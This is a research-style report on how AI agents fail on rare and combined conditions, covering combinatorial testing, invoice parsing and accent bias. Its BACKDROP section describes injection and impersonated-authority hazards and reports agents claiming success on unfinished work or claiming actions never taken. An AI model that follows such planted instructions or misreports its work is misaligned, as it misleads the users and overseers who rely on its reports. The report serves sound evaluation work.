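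Tool errors also played a smaller role in tests of working agents. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out office tasks in the business software ServiceNow. Tool errors were about as frequent in the tasks it completed as in the ones it failed, so it generally recovered from them. But an agent can't retry a call after it has been shut down. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined failed benchmark runs and found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had shut down the coordinating agent. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

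In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) studied 35 customer-service and other business agents on the platform of their employer, Yellow.ai. They observed production regressions, where an agent stopped doing something it had done correctly before. Most of these came from four errors: skipping required tool calls, breaking explicit rules, taking steps in the wrong order, and jumping to the end of a procedure. Such errors can occur on common requests. For example, an agent might ask why a customer is cancelling before checking that the customer is allowed to cancel.

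However, they looked for regressions by running the same tests every day. A model had written the tests from each business's requirements, and staff had reviewed them. The tests included boundary conditions and tool failures, but they couldn't cover requests that neither the model nor the staff had thought of.

Wang and colleagues also found that agents often fail despite having the right information. In 72% of 95 failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95. More examples of unusual inputs would not obviously help an agent that ignores what it has already read.

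**Inconsistency between runs.** An agent can also fail on a request it handled correctly a minute earlier. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each test task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Agents often solved a task in some runs and failed it in others. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

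If an agent fails at random on 2% of every kind of request, most of its failures will be on common requests, because those make up most of the traffic. Random failures also make it harder to check whether a fix worked. If the agent fails on a particular request one time in twenty, a single retest has a 95% chance of passing even if nothing has changed.

Rabanser and colleagues also found that rewording a task could turn success into failure, and that models differed widely in how often this happened. "End my plan" has the same intent as "cancel my subscription", so a failure on "End my plan" is a common-case failure if one counts intents, but may be a rare-case failure if one counts phrasings.

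A company could test the claim on its own agent by grouping a random sample of requests according to how the agent should handle them, and marking which groups are rare before looking at any results. Reviewers would then check successes as well as complaints, and the company would divide the error rate on rare requests by the rate on common ones and compare the result with the threshold (1 − q) ÷ q. It should also compare rare and common requests of similar complexity. If the rare ones fail more often only because they take more steps, the agent needs to get better at long tasks, and adding examples of rare requests may not help much.

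### The number of failures and their cost

Rare cases can cause a minority of the failures and most of the damage. To compare costs, multiply each error rate by the average cost of a failure, c_t for rare requests and c_h for common ones. Rare cases then account for most of the cost when

(e_t × c_t) ÷ (e_h × c_h) > (1 − q) ÷ q

Suppose the shop's agent fails on 1% of both common and rare requests. Out of 100,000 requests, it fails on 800 common ones and 200 rare ones. If each failure costs $5 on a common request and $100 on a rare one, the common failures cost $4,000 in total and the rare ones $20,000, so rare cases cause 20% of the failures but 83% of the cost.

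Rare cases can also cause most of the failures but less than half of the cost. In the first example, rare requests caused 2,000 of the 2,800 failures. If each of those is a needless handoff to staff that costs $2, and each of the 800 common failures is a wrong refund that costs $20, the rare failures cost the shop $4,000 and the common ones cost $16,000.

Koopman writes that, for systems that can kill people, "risk matters more than frequency", and a rare but severe event still needs a safe response. Rabanser and colleagues similarly report the frequency of an agent's rule violations separately from their severity, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score. An average would make an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time look good even if it causes a catastrophe the other 1% of the time. In their customer-service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common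 violations, and high-severity violations were rare. A shop could measure the common violations from a fairly small sample but might need a very large one to see any high-severity violations.

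## Why do ordinary conditions cause failures when they occur together?

A request can be rare even if everything in it is common. Suppose a woman asks a shop's agent to take back a coffee grinder that a friend ordered for her as a gift. Half of the order hasn't shipped yet, and the friend paid partly in euros on one card and partly in dollars on another. The shop sees each of these conditions every day and has a rule for each. The recipient of a gift gets store credit. If an order has partly shipped, the agent refunds only what the shop has already charged. If a customer paid in two currencies, the agent refunds each part to the card it came from.

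Each rule works on its own, but here the gift rule sends the money to the woman while the currency rule sends it to her friend. The agent also has to work out how much the shop charged to each card for the grinder. It may have passed tests on each of the three rules without anybody checking what it does when they conflict.

Koopman gives a similar example from driving, with two scenes that each contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. In one, a pedestrian rests a hand on a fixed signpost, so the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross, and drive on. In the other, a construction worker is holding the pole, and the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round to "slow". Any reasonable set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

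### How many combinations does a pilot miss?

Suppose the shop lists 20 such conditions, each present in 10% of requests and independent of the others. A particular pair occurs together in 10% × 10% = 1% of requests, and a particular triple in 0.1%. The chance that no request in a 500-request pilot combines a given set of k conditions is (1 − 0.1^k)^500.

| Conditions occurring together | Number of possible sets | Share of requests containing a given set | Expected in the 500-request pilot | Chance that the pilot contains none | Expected in a month of 50,000 |
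|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10% | 50 | practically 0 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 190 | 1% | 5 | 0.7% | 500 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% | 50 |
| 4 | 4,845 | 0.01% | 0.05 | 95% | 5 |

The pilot will probably miss only one or two of the 190 pairs, but it will miss about 690 of the 1,140 triples (61%). Each of those triples will occur about 50 times in a month of production.

Together, requests with three or more conditions make up 32% of the traffic. About a quarter of all production requests contain at least one combination of three conditions that never appeared in the pilot, even though the pilot covered each condition on the list dozens of times.

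Real conditions are not independent. Gift orders and gift cards both peak at Christmas, and a software download can't be part-shipped. This tends to concentrate traffic in fewer combinations, which helps the pilot cover it. Most combinations are also harmless. Gift wrapping, for example, has no effect on a change of phone number. Any of the 690 missing triples could cause a failure, but most of them probably don't.

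### Longer tasks meet more conditions

Conditions also build up during a task. If each step has a 2% chance of including something unusual, such as a timeout or a record with a blank field, a 20-step task has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98^20) of including at least one. The chance is 10% for a five-step task and 64% for a 50-step task. About 6% of 20-step tasks have two or more.

An agent can meet an unusual condition without failing. One that handles nine out of ten such conditions would fail about 4% of 20-step tasks because of the ones it can't handle. But a pilot of short, simple tasks will understate the problem.

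*VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests voice agents on simulated phone calls about bank cards. Simple calls had one identity check and at most one change to the records. Complex calls had several tool calls, more than one card, a database change in the middle of the call, or a trickier identity check. Agents completed 65.8% of the simple calls and 52.2% of the complex ones. Every agent did worse on the complex calls than on any other group, including calls where the caller pressured it to break the rules. The complex calls were longer and also combined more conditions, so these figures can't separate the effect of length from the effect of combination.

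### Combinatorial testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a NIST guide (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), describes how parts of an application that have worked for months start to fail when usage suddenly jumps. Sometimes the cause is that new customers' records contain an "oddball combination of values" that nobody has entered before. The guide's remedy is combinatorial testing.

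1. List the factors that might affect the result, and give each a few values. A factor with a wide range, such as the order total, has to be divided into bands.
2. Choose a number t. The tests will include every combination of values for every set of t factors, which testers call t-way coverage. With t = 2, it is called pairwise testing.
3. Use software to generate a covering array, a table with one test per row, in which any t columns contain every combination of their values.
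4. Work out the correct result for each row, then run the tests.

With the three conditions from the coffee grinder, a pairwise covering array needs four tests instead of the eight possible ones.

| Test | Gift order | Part-shipped | Two currencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no. Test 3 would reveal the conflict between the gift rule and the currency rule. No test combines all three conditions, though, so the tests would miss a mistake that occurs only when all three are present.

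The reduction in tests grows quickly with more factors. For ten yes-or-no factors, 13 tests cover every triple, compared with 1,024 for every possible combination. In general, the number of tests needed to cover every set of t factors grows in proportion to v^t × log n, for n factors with v values each. Raising t therefore adds many more tests than adding factors does. An earlier article, Kuhn, Lei and Kacker's *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (2008), reports that 20 factors with five values each require 444 tests to cover all triples and 3,019 to cover all sets of four.

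By the same formula, the shop could cover every triple of its 20 conditions with roughly 20 tests, whereas a random pilot of 500 misses most of them. The array does this by including each condition in about half of the tests, even though each appears in only a tenth of real traffic. As with other test sets that even out how often conditions appear, an agent's score on these tests therefore doesn't predict how it will perform in production.

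### How many conditions does a software failure need?

Covering every combination of three conditions is enough only if failures rarely need four or more. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from the development of a large NASA system for scientific data and counted how many conditions each failure required. The 2010 guide lists their results alongside those for other kinds of software.

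| Software | Failures needing one condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Four or fewer | Six or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Web browser | 29% | 76% | 95% | 97% | 100% |
| Web server | 42% | 70% | 89% | 96% | 100% |
| NASA data system | 68% | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Network security | 17% | 62% | 87% | 98% | 100% |

Between 32% and 83% of the failures needed at least two conditions at once, but none needed more than six. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. One or two factors trigger most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three, four or more. If the rule holds, testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations would find nearly all failures. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", but qualifies this with "within reason".

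Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and some browser and server reports were ambiguous, so a few of the highest counts may be too high. Pairwise tests do much worse on some software than on others. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo cite tests of the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, where testing pairs of values revealed over 80% of the flaws in the planning itself but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

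A single value can also cause a finished product to fail, without a rare combination of conditions. On the warship USS Yorktown, a zero in one database field crashed the network and disabled the ship.

### Does the interaction rule apply to language models?

There are good reasons to doubt that the rule applies to language models. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that it might reflect how people write programs. Of 7,685 branching conditions in aircraft software, 74% depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer. If few branches depend on four or more variables, few failures should either. A language model has no such branches. NIST similarly notes that the behaviour of neural networks in general depends on connections formed from large volumes of input, not on written logic.

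A bigger difficulty is that nobody can list all the factors. According to the 2004 study, its argument holds if variables have a small set of values and the software doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. But an agent's result can depend on the customer's wording, the order in which she mentions things, a note in an old record and what the agent said four messages ago. Grouping the values of these factors into bands doesn't work well either, because it assumes that all the values in a band lead to the same behaviour. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues showed that a new wording, or just another run, can change the result, so passing one test doesn't show that the agent will always handle that combination correctly.

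The method is still useful for the tools and databases around the model, which are mostly conventional software, so the rule may well apply to them. The shop can also use it to check a pilot it has already run. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* notes that any set of tests covers some share of the t-way combinations, however people chose them. The shop could go through its 500 requests, mark which of the 20 conditions each one had, and list the missing triples, though the list would cover only conditions that someone thought of. Somebody who knows the policy could then pick out the triples where two rules conflict.

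### Experiments with combined conditions

Agents perform much worse when a task has just one added complication. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making one change at a time to 25 tasks from each of two agent benchmarks. Each change was made to the user's request, the written procedure, the earlier context or the tool descriptions, and it removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error. Across ten models, the average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on banking, consulting and law tasks, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on tasks that use many software tools.

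*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that two complications together can do more harm than one would expect from each alone. The study tested chatbots without tools, so they weren't agents in the full sense, but they had to follow company rules much like the shop's. The researchers generated 30 imaginary companies with 882 rules between them, and wrote 900 requests that each involved at least two rules. For comparison, they split every request into simpler ones that each involved a single rule.

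Five models made errors on 2.4% to 4.2% of the single-rule requests and 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined ones. If a model got each rule wrong independently 3% of the time, it would make errors on about 9% of requests with three rules, so the combination itself caused most of the errors. Requests with several rules that didn't affect one another had an error rate of only 1.3%. Length made little difference, and two rules caused about as many errors as three. That last result is mildly encouraging for pairwise testing because it suggests that many of the problems appear as soon as two rules interact.

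These rates are too high to use as a forecast, because the researchers designed the requests to make a model likely to follow one rule and fail to apply another. On two models, the error rate was 31.9% for these targeted requests and 10.7% for combined requests created without that aim.

Liu and colleagues also had people label 1,000 real exchanges from one company's chatbots. The error rate was 9.4% for requests that involved a single rule and 29.0% for those that involved more than one. The multi-rule requests made up 48% of the sample and 79% of the errors. They were common as a group, although any particular combination of rules may have been rare. A company that sorted its failures by intent could easily miss this pattern.

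*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested single tool calls with pairs of problems, such as two tools with confusingly similar descriptions and a tool result that contains several plausible answers. Seven models succeeded 97.9% of the time on clean tasks. When the problems were moderately severe, the models succeeded 44.8% of the time on the pairs, compared with 62.1% on the harder problem alone. When the problems were severe, they succeeded 20.0% of the time on the pairs and 29.2% on the harder problem alone.

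If the two problems had acted independently, their average success rates would imply success on roughly 55% of the moderate pairs and 21% of the severe ones. Models did worse than that on the moderate pairs and about the same on the severe ones. In a couple of cases, the pair was easier than the harder problem alone, possibly because the second problem came with a clear error message. The researchers tested only five kinds of pair and left out those on which nearly every model failed.

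### The BACKDROP study

A much larger experiment from September 2026 found that the harm from different problems can also overlap. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, built a test called BACKDROP from 618 existing tasks in a simulated world of nine apps, including email and payments. They kept each task and its correct outcome the same, and planted up to four hazards around it:

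- **Authority:** someone other than the user asks for a change to the task. For example, the user has chosen a new password, and a contact emails to say the agent should set a different one.
- **Injection:** text in a record tells the agent to do something unrelated.
- **Boundary:** a message asks for a change in an app that the task doesn't involve.
- **Fault:** the agent tries to save a change and gets an error that doesn't reveal whether the change went through.

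Each task had a clean version, a version for each hazard that applied to it, and a version with all of those hazards, for 3,678 versions in total. On average, sixteen models passed 69.5% of the clean versions and 31.3% of the versions with all the hazards. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

The authority hazard caused the most failures of any single hazard. It made models fail an average of 42% of the tasks they had passed, compared with 10% for injection. The agents mostly ignored instructions hidden in records, but often followed a plausible message from someone the user knew.

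The losses from the four hazards tested separately add up to 67.3 percentage points, but the loss with all four present was only 38.2. Some overlap is inevitable because a task can fail only once. But every model did better than it would have if the hazards had acted independently, which suggests that they tended to cause failures on the same tasks. Four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, passed more tasks with all four hazards than with the authority message alone. Perhaps seeing several odd messages at once made these models more suspicious.

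Combining the hazards also produced new kinds of failure. Lia and Dipta ran a second grading program that checked the databases, the log of tool calls and the agent's messages for seven types of misbehaviour, including some that can occur even in a run that passes. Of the failures it flagged when all the hazards were present, 18.9% had not appeared on the same task with any single hazard, a figure they treat as an upper limit. Agents also more often claimed success on unfinished work or claimed actions they had never taken, doing so in 27.4% of clean runs and 61.4% of runs with all the hazards.

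BACKDROP can't be used to predict how often a company's own agent will fail, because real tasks seldom involve four hazards at once, and an injected instruction is more an attack than an ordinary condition. The fault hazard is the closest to the shop's daily work. In 41% of the runs where agents mishandled it, the same action took effect twice, which for the shop could mean paying a refund twice.

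### Several requests in one conversation

Users also combine ordinary conditions when they ask for more than one thing. In one case from *HoosierHelp* (2026), a test of agents that direct people to social services, a cooperative user asked for help with public safety and with food. The agent acknowledged both needs, found a police department, and finished without searching for food assistance.

The sequence of actions can matter too. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes agents that make an irreversible change to one item before checking whether the customer wants other changes to the same order. If the shop allows only one exchange per order, the customer then can't exchange the other items.

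Sometimes separating the requests fixes the problem. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a customer who wanted several returns, a change to a pending order, a new address and tracking details. The agent tried to handle these together, mixed up the orders, and said everything was up to date. A version that handled the requests in stages and checked each order before changing it got them right. Separating requests wouldn't help with the coffee grinder, which is a single refund. In that case, the shop has to decide whether the gift rule or the currency rule takes priority and write that into its policy.

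## Why do unusual document layouts defeat document-processing agents?

An unusual layout makes it harder to tell what the words and numbers on a page refer to. Current models can read nearly all the text on a clean page, but an agent can read every figure on an invoice correctly and still mistake a subtotal for the total, or the order number for the invoice number. The record it creates looks like any other, so the mistake triggers no error message.

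### One invoice, step by step

Suppose the imaginary shop has a second agent that pays its suppliers. A pottery the shop has never used sends a three-page scanned invoice for mugs.

If a PDF contains digital text, software can copy the words and their positions directly. A scan is only a picture, so the agent needs optical character recognition (OCR) or a model that reads images. Pages might also be sideways, or a file might contain two invoices, and an agent that expects one may pay only one of them. Researchers often remove such problems before testing. Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues (2023) straightened skewed pages, split files that held several documents, and skipped documents with handwritten key information when preparing the labelled business documents for *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction*.

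Next, the agent parses each page, turning it into text and tables. If one price cell spans three rows, software that expects a price in every row may leave two rows blank or move the prices below into the gap. A stamp can cover a digit. If someone at the pottery has crossed out "12 mugs" and written "10" beside it, a parser that drops the crossing-out leaves the agent unable to tell which quantity is right. Parsers can also add content. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows a page for which Mistral OCR 4.1 produced a table of percentages that wasn't in the document.

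The agent then extracts the fields it needs, such as the invoice number, due date and total, using labels and positions that vary between suppliers. *EvoKIE* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that looks for "Invoice No." and misses "No of invoice" on a nearly identical page. When a table runs over several pages, the agent may also mistake a subtotal for the total. Page one of the pottery's invoice ends with "carried forward: $1,840", but the total, $2,310, is on page three.

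Most systems then check the arithmetic, such as whether the items add up to the total. If the agent took all its data from page one, this check passes, because the items on that page do add up to $1,840. Arithmetic checks also can't detect a wrong invoice number. *CloudScan* (Palm, Winther and Laws, 2017) describes a commercial invoice system that uses such sums to choose between possible totals and to calculate missing ones. This corrects some errors, but a total calculated from the other figures can't be used to check them. A check can also fail because the supplier made a mistake (Lonkar, 2026, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*).

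Finally, the agent records the invoice in the accounts and schedules the payment. If it has stored the order number as the invoice number, the shop's software may not flag a second copy of the invoice, and the shop may pay the pottery twice.

### How many layouts does a company receive?

A layout is the arrangement of fields on a page, and a template is a layout that someone uses repeatedly. Each supplier typically has its own template. Some suppliers send invoices every week and others send only one, so layouts have a long tail too.

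The best public measurement of how common different layouts are comes from DocILE's 932,467 unlabelled documents, which are invoices and similar papers from American broadcasters and from industry archives. Software sorted them by layout, and the largest groups had up to 100,000 documents, or about 11% of the collection. But 18.8% of the documents matched none of the 1,152 layouts in the labelled set. In a sample of 100 documents, the software found a match for 72, and 86% of those matches were correct.

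Private collections have similar tails. *DocReader* (2021) used 1.5 million invoices in which most templates appeared only once. *Chargrid* (2018) used 12,000 invoices in which most vendors also appeared once and none more than six times, although it selected those invoices from more than 35,000. CloudScan's customers, by contrast, received 326,471 invoices from 8,911 senders, an average of 37 per sender.

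Most invoice layouts can appear only once even when most invoices use a common layout. Suppose a shop receives 1,000 invoices a year, 80 from each of ten regular suppliers and one from each of 200 others, and each supplier has its own layout. One-off layouts are then 95% of the layouts but 20% of the invoices. A random pilot of 100 invoices would include about 20 of the one-offs. The shop could fix every problem they revealed, but it would gain little from any fix that applied to only one layout, because that supplier may never send another invoice.

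### Tests on seen and unseen templates

Older systems learned from labelled documents, so researchers could test them separately on layouts they were and weren't trained on. The usual measure is F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of extracted values that are correct) and recall (the share of values on the page that the system found).

| Test | Familiar layouts | New layouts |
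|---|---|---|
| CloudScan, eight invoice fields | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| DocILE, fields outside the item table | 0.742 | 0.524 |
| VRDU, registration forms | 0.905 | 0.773 |
| VRDU, advertising invoices | 0.465 | 0.463 |

In DocILE, "familiar" means at least four training documents with the same layout. The score rose from 0.524 with none to 0.620 with one to three. The effect of new layouts also varied by field. CloudScan's F1 for order numbers fell from 0.760 to 0.523 on new templates, while its score for currency rose slightly.

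The two rows from *VRDU* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) show the best of four models after training on 200 documents. On the registration forms, the four models lost between 13 and 27 points out of 100 on an unseen template, but on the advertising invoices they lost less than two. The registration forms had only three templates, each a different official form, so an unseen template differed in more than layout. The advertising invoices all came from TV stations and contained much the same information. Their scores were low mainly because the models handled the rows of the item table badly on any template.

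Some public benchmarks hid this problem because their test documents resembled their training documents. *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (2023) measured this similarity in common benchmarks and proposed new splits that put unfamiliar documents in the test sets.

### What can current models read?

General-purpose models can now read a page without training on its template. These models and the newest specialized parsers do very well on clean pages. The most widely used parsing test is OmniDocBench, which has 1,651 pages of ten document types in version 1.6. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 96.58 out of 100 for a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) lists 96.83 for its own system and 96.87 for a rival, TeleOCR.

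A third of each of those scores is for mathematical formulas, so they measure performance on invoices less well than they seem to. The same models also do worse on pages that are new to them. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduced PureDocBench, a set of 1,475 pages that language models generated from scratch, partly to avoid pages that were already in training data. It scores them the same way as OmniDocBench. TeleOCR got 87.2 on the clean pages and OvisOCR2 got 81.5. The new pages may be harder, so the drop doesn't prove that the models had learned the older test.

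The researchers then degraded the same pages by photographing printouts, photocopies and screens, or by compressing screenshots as social media apps do. The content was identical, so any drop in score came from the condition of the image. TeleOCR fell to 69.1, Claude Opus 5 from 83.0 to 75.3, and Gemini 3.6 Flash from 80.0 to 75.7. On average, general-purpose models lost 9.3 points and specialized multi-stage parsers lost 14.2, so the best parser for clean PDFs may be a poor choice for photos taken on a delivery driver's phone.

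ParseBench-2, from November 2026, breaks its scores down by type of content across 4,317 pages. These are three of its five highest-scoring systems:

| System | Text | Tables | Charts | Forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaParse (Agentic Plus) | 90.3 | 94.6 | 92.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 74.1 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 4 argon (low) | 89.7 | 92.8 | 68.2 | 77.2 |

LlamaIndex makes LlamaParse and also created the benchmark, so LlamaParse's first place deserves some caution. The pattern across the columns is probably more reliable than the ranking. Forms are still fairly hard. The test set includes government forms from 30 countries, as well as blank forms, where a parser has to keep the empty fields without inventing values.

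Two older weaknesses have largely gone. Many early invoice systems needed a labelled example of a template before they could read it, but GPT-6.1 Sol got 97.6% of the fields right on real logistics invoices without any examples. Tables are also no longer the obvious weak point. In the VRDU tests, one model scored 60 to 70 points lower on table rows than on other fields, whereas the systems above score higher on tables than on plain text. These results come from different tests, so the numbers can't be compared directly.

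### Why does field accuracy mislead?

A company pays an invoice as a whole, so one wrong field can make the payment wrong. If an agent gets each field right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets all n fields right with probability p^n. At 99% accuracy per field, it gets about 74% of 30-field documents fully right (0.99^30 ≈ 0.74). To get 99% of them fully right, it would need 99.97% accuracy per field.

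Errors are rarely independent, and the share of fully correct documents depends on how they cluster. At 99% field accuracy, a 30-field document has 0.3 errors on average, and anywhere from 70% to 99% of documents can be fully correct. The share is 70% if no document has more than one error, and 99% if all the errors fall in documents where every field is wrong.

The experiments in *EvoKIE* show both patterns. Liu and colleagues tested current models and SAIL, a method that shows a model a few similar documents before it reads the new one, on three sets of documents. The fourth column below shows the results of applying the formula to their field accuracies.

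| Documents and system | Fields | Field accuracy | Fully correct if errors were independent | Actually fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices in 50 layouts, GPT-6.1 Sol | 31 | 97.7% | 49% | 65.0% |
| DocILE, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 36 | 87.7% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Logistics invoices, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 14 | 97.7% | 72% | 74.7% |
| Logistics invoices, SAIL | 14 | 83.2% | 8% | 73.7% |

Kimi and SAIL got almost the same share of logistics invoices entirely right, although SAIL made seven times as many field errors. SAIL's errors were all in about a quarter of the invoices, where it got roughly nine in 14 fields wrong. That may be the better way to fail, since a reviewer is more likely to notice an invoice that is mostly wrong than one with a single wrong digit.

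When measuring field accuracy, Liu and colleagues also count a field as correct if the document doesn't contain it and the system leaves it blank. An international bank account number appears only five times in DocILE's 5,180 training documents, so a system that never extracted one would still be 99.9% accurate on that field. F1 excludes these correct blanks, and Kimi's F1 on DocILE was only 0.48.

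Strange layouts probably explain only part of that low score. DocILE has separate fields for the customer's order number, the vendor's order number and any other order number, so a model can read all three correctly and still put them in the wrong fields. SAIL's examples raised F1 to 0.75 and the share of fully correct documents to 18%, which suggests that part of the difficulty is learning what each field should contain. A company can help by defining the fields more clearly.

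*EvoKIE*'s method groups documents by which extraction rules work on them, rather than by how they look. Software writes a small program for each group, and the program can reject a document that doesn't fit. The method raised the share of fully correct logistics invoices from 74.7% to 89.9%, a gain of about 15 invoices if the test set had 99, which would fit the percentages. On DocILE, which has a long tail of layouts, it got only 25% of documents fully right.

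An average also doesn't reflect which field is wrong. Doulcet and colleagues note that a wrong digit barely changes the similarity score of a long page. An older measure gave 98.6 to both the page with the invented percentage table and a faithful version. Their own measure, which caps a page's score when it detects serious errors, gave them 58.7 and 100 respectively. Doulcet and colleagues chose the penalties themselves, but a company can change them to suit its work.

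### When should an agent accept a document automatically?

Lonkar's November 2026 study proposes that companies sort errors by their consequences before they test anything. It has five classes:

- **C0:** cosmetic errors that don't affect the meaning
- **C1:** errors in descriptive details with little impact
- **C2:** errors that affect operations
- **C3:** errors that matter financially or confuse identities
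- **C4:** errors that affect safety, compliance or legal duties

The class depends on both the field and how it is used. A wrong date might be C2 in a search index but C4 if it sets a filing deadline.

The company then sets a separate limit, or gate, for each kind of critical error, such as wrong amounts, identifiers, currencies, or plus and minus signs. A system may process documents automatically only if

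overall score ≥ τ, and U_g ≤ η_g for every gate g

where τ is the minimum overall score, η_g is the highest error rate the company will tolerate for gate g, and U_g is a cautious upper estimate of the real rate. U_g stays above zero even when a test finds no errors, so a small pilot can't pass a strict gate.

Under this rule, a system can't make up for bad amounts with excellent descriptions, as it could with an ordinary average. In an example from Lonkar, a model reads a payroll payment of 480,000 rupees on a bank statement as money coming in. It gets nearly every character right but the sign wrong. The printed balance falls from 2,610,250 to 2,130,250, so a check on the running balance catches the error and the system sends the statement to a person.

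The study is theoretical, and its bank statement is invented. It doesn't measure how many errors the gates would stop or how much work they would create for reviewers. Some companies do use a similar principle, though. *Null over wrong* (Mittal, Mauch and John, 2026) describes an invoice system at the payments company BILL that leaves a field empty when it can't extract the value reliably. Empty fields go to manual review, whereas wrong values cause trouble later, when the accounts don't match. When a supplier joins, a powerful model writes detailed instructions for each layout, and a cheaper model follows them from then on. This makes sense for a supplier that sends 80 invoices a year, but for the pottery the system would have to write a set of instructions to read one invoice.

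Gates can also hide failures in the tail if a company measures all its invoices together. Suppose the shop's agent gets the amount wrong on 1% of invoices from regular suppliers and 10% of those from one-off suppliers. With the 80:20 mix from earlier, the overall error rate is 2.8%, which would reliably pass a 3% limit in a large enough test. Lonkar recommends reporting known and unseen templates separately, and *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) gives similar advice for scans, stamps, handwriting and rare suppliers. The shop could then let the agent pay its ten regular suppliers and have a person check the first invoice from anyone new.

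## How much do dialects, accents and typos raise failure rates?

In the 2026 tests of agents, an unfamiliar accent or dialect lowered task success by zero to almost 20 percentage points, depending on the agent and the variety of English. Casual typing lowered it much less. Accents affect only agents that take spoken requests, because they are differences in pronunciation. Dialects also differ in grammar and vocabulary, so they can affect agents that take written requests.

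Say a customer phones the imaginary shop about a lamp. The agent may mishear her. Even with a perfect transcript, it may misunderstand what she wants. In African American English, "I done sent it back" means that she has already returned the lamp, but the agent might start a new return. Or it may understand the request but pass a wrong value to a tool. A British customer may write 3 April as 3/4, and an American shop's agent could read that as 4 March and reject the return as too late.

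The model may also judge the customer differently because of how she speaks. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026), a study of email agents, cites 2024 work by Hofmann and colleagues that linked dialect prejudice in language models to decisions about people's character, employability and criminality. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when patient descriptions varied in style but kept the same medical content. If a shop's agent decides whether to believe a customer who says her parcel never arrived, a similar bias could lead it to refuse her a refund.

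### Failures that fall on the same people

Most rare conditions arise only occasionally for any one customer. She might return a gift bought in two currencies once in her life, but she has the same accent every time she calls. Her way of speaking may be common where she lives but almost absent from the shop's tests. Chen and colleagues point out that most benchmarks contain only one wording of each task.

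Suppose 2% of the shop's callers have an accent that its phone agent handles badly. The agent fails on 30% of their calls and 10% of everyone else's. The overall failure rate is 10.4%, so the accent barely raises it, and these callers account for only about 6% of the failures. A pilot of 500 calls would include about ten of their calls, and about three of those would fail.

The problem is easier to see if the shop counts customers instead of calls. Out of 1,000 customers who each call six times, about 21 will have at least three failed calls, and five of those 21 will be among the 20 customers with the accent. So 2% of customers make up about a quarter of those the agent fails repeatedly. This calculation treats each call as independent, so it probably underestimates repeated failures. If the agent mishears a caller's surname every time, she may never get past the identity check.

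### Speech recognition

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested five commercial systems and found an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *TRIDENT* (2025), a paper on emergency calls in the Caribbean.

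Newer systems make far fewer errors. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, ran nine openly available models on about 26,000 recordings of people in the US reading the same set of sentences. They also used about 16,000 recordings from a collection in which speakers report their own accents. These are the word error rates for five of the models:

| Speech model | White speakers | Black speakers | US accent | Indian accent |
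|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.3% | 41.6% | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Whisper-small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 11.5% | 17.6% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% |

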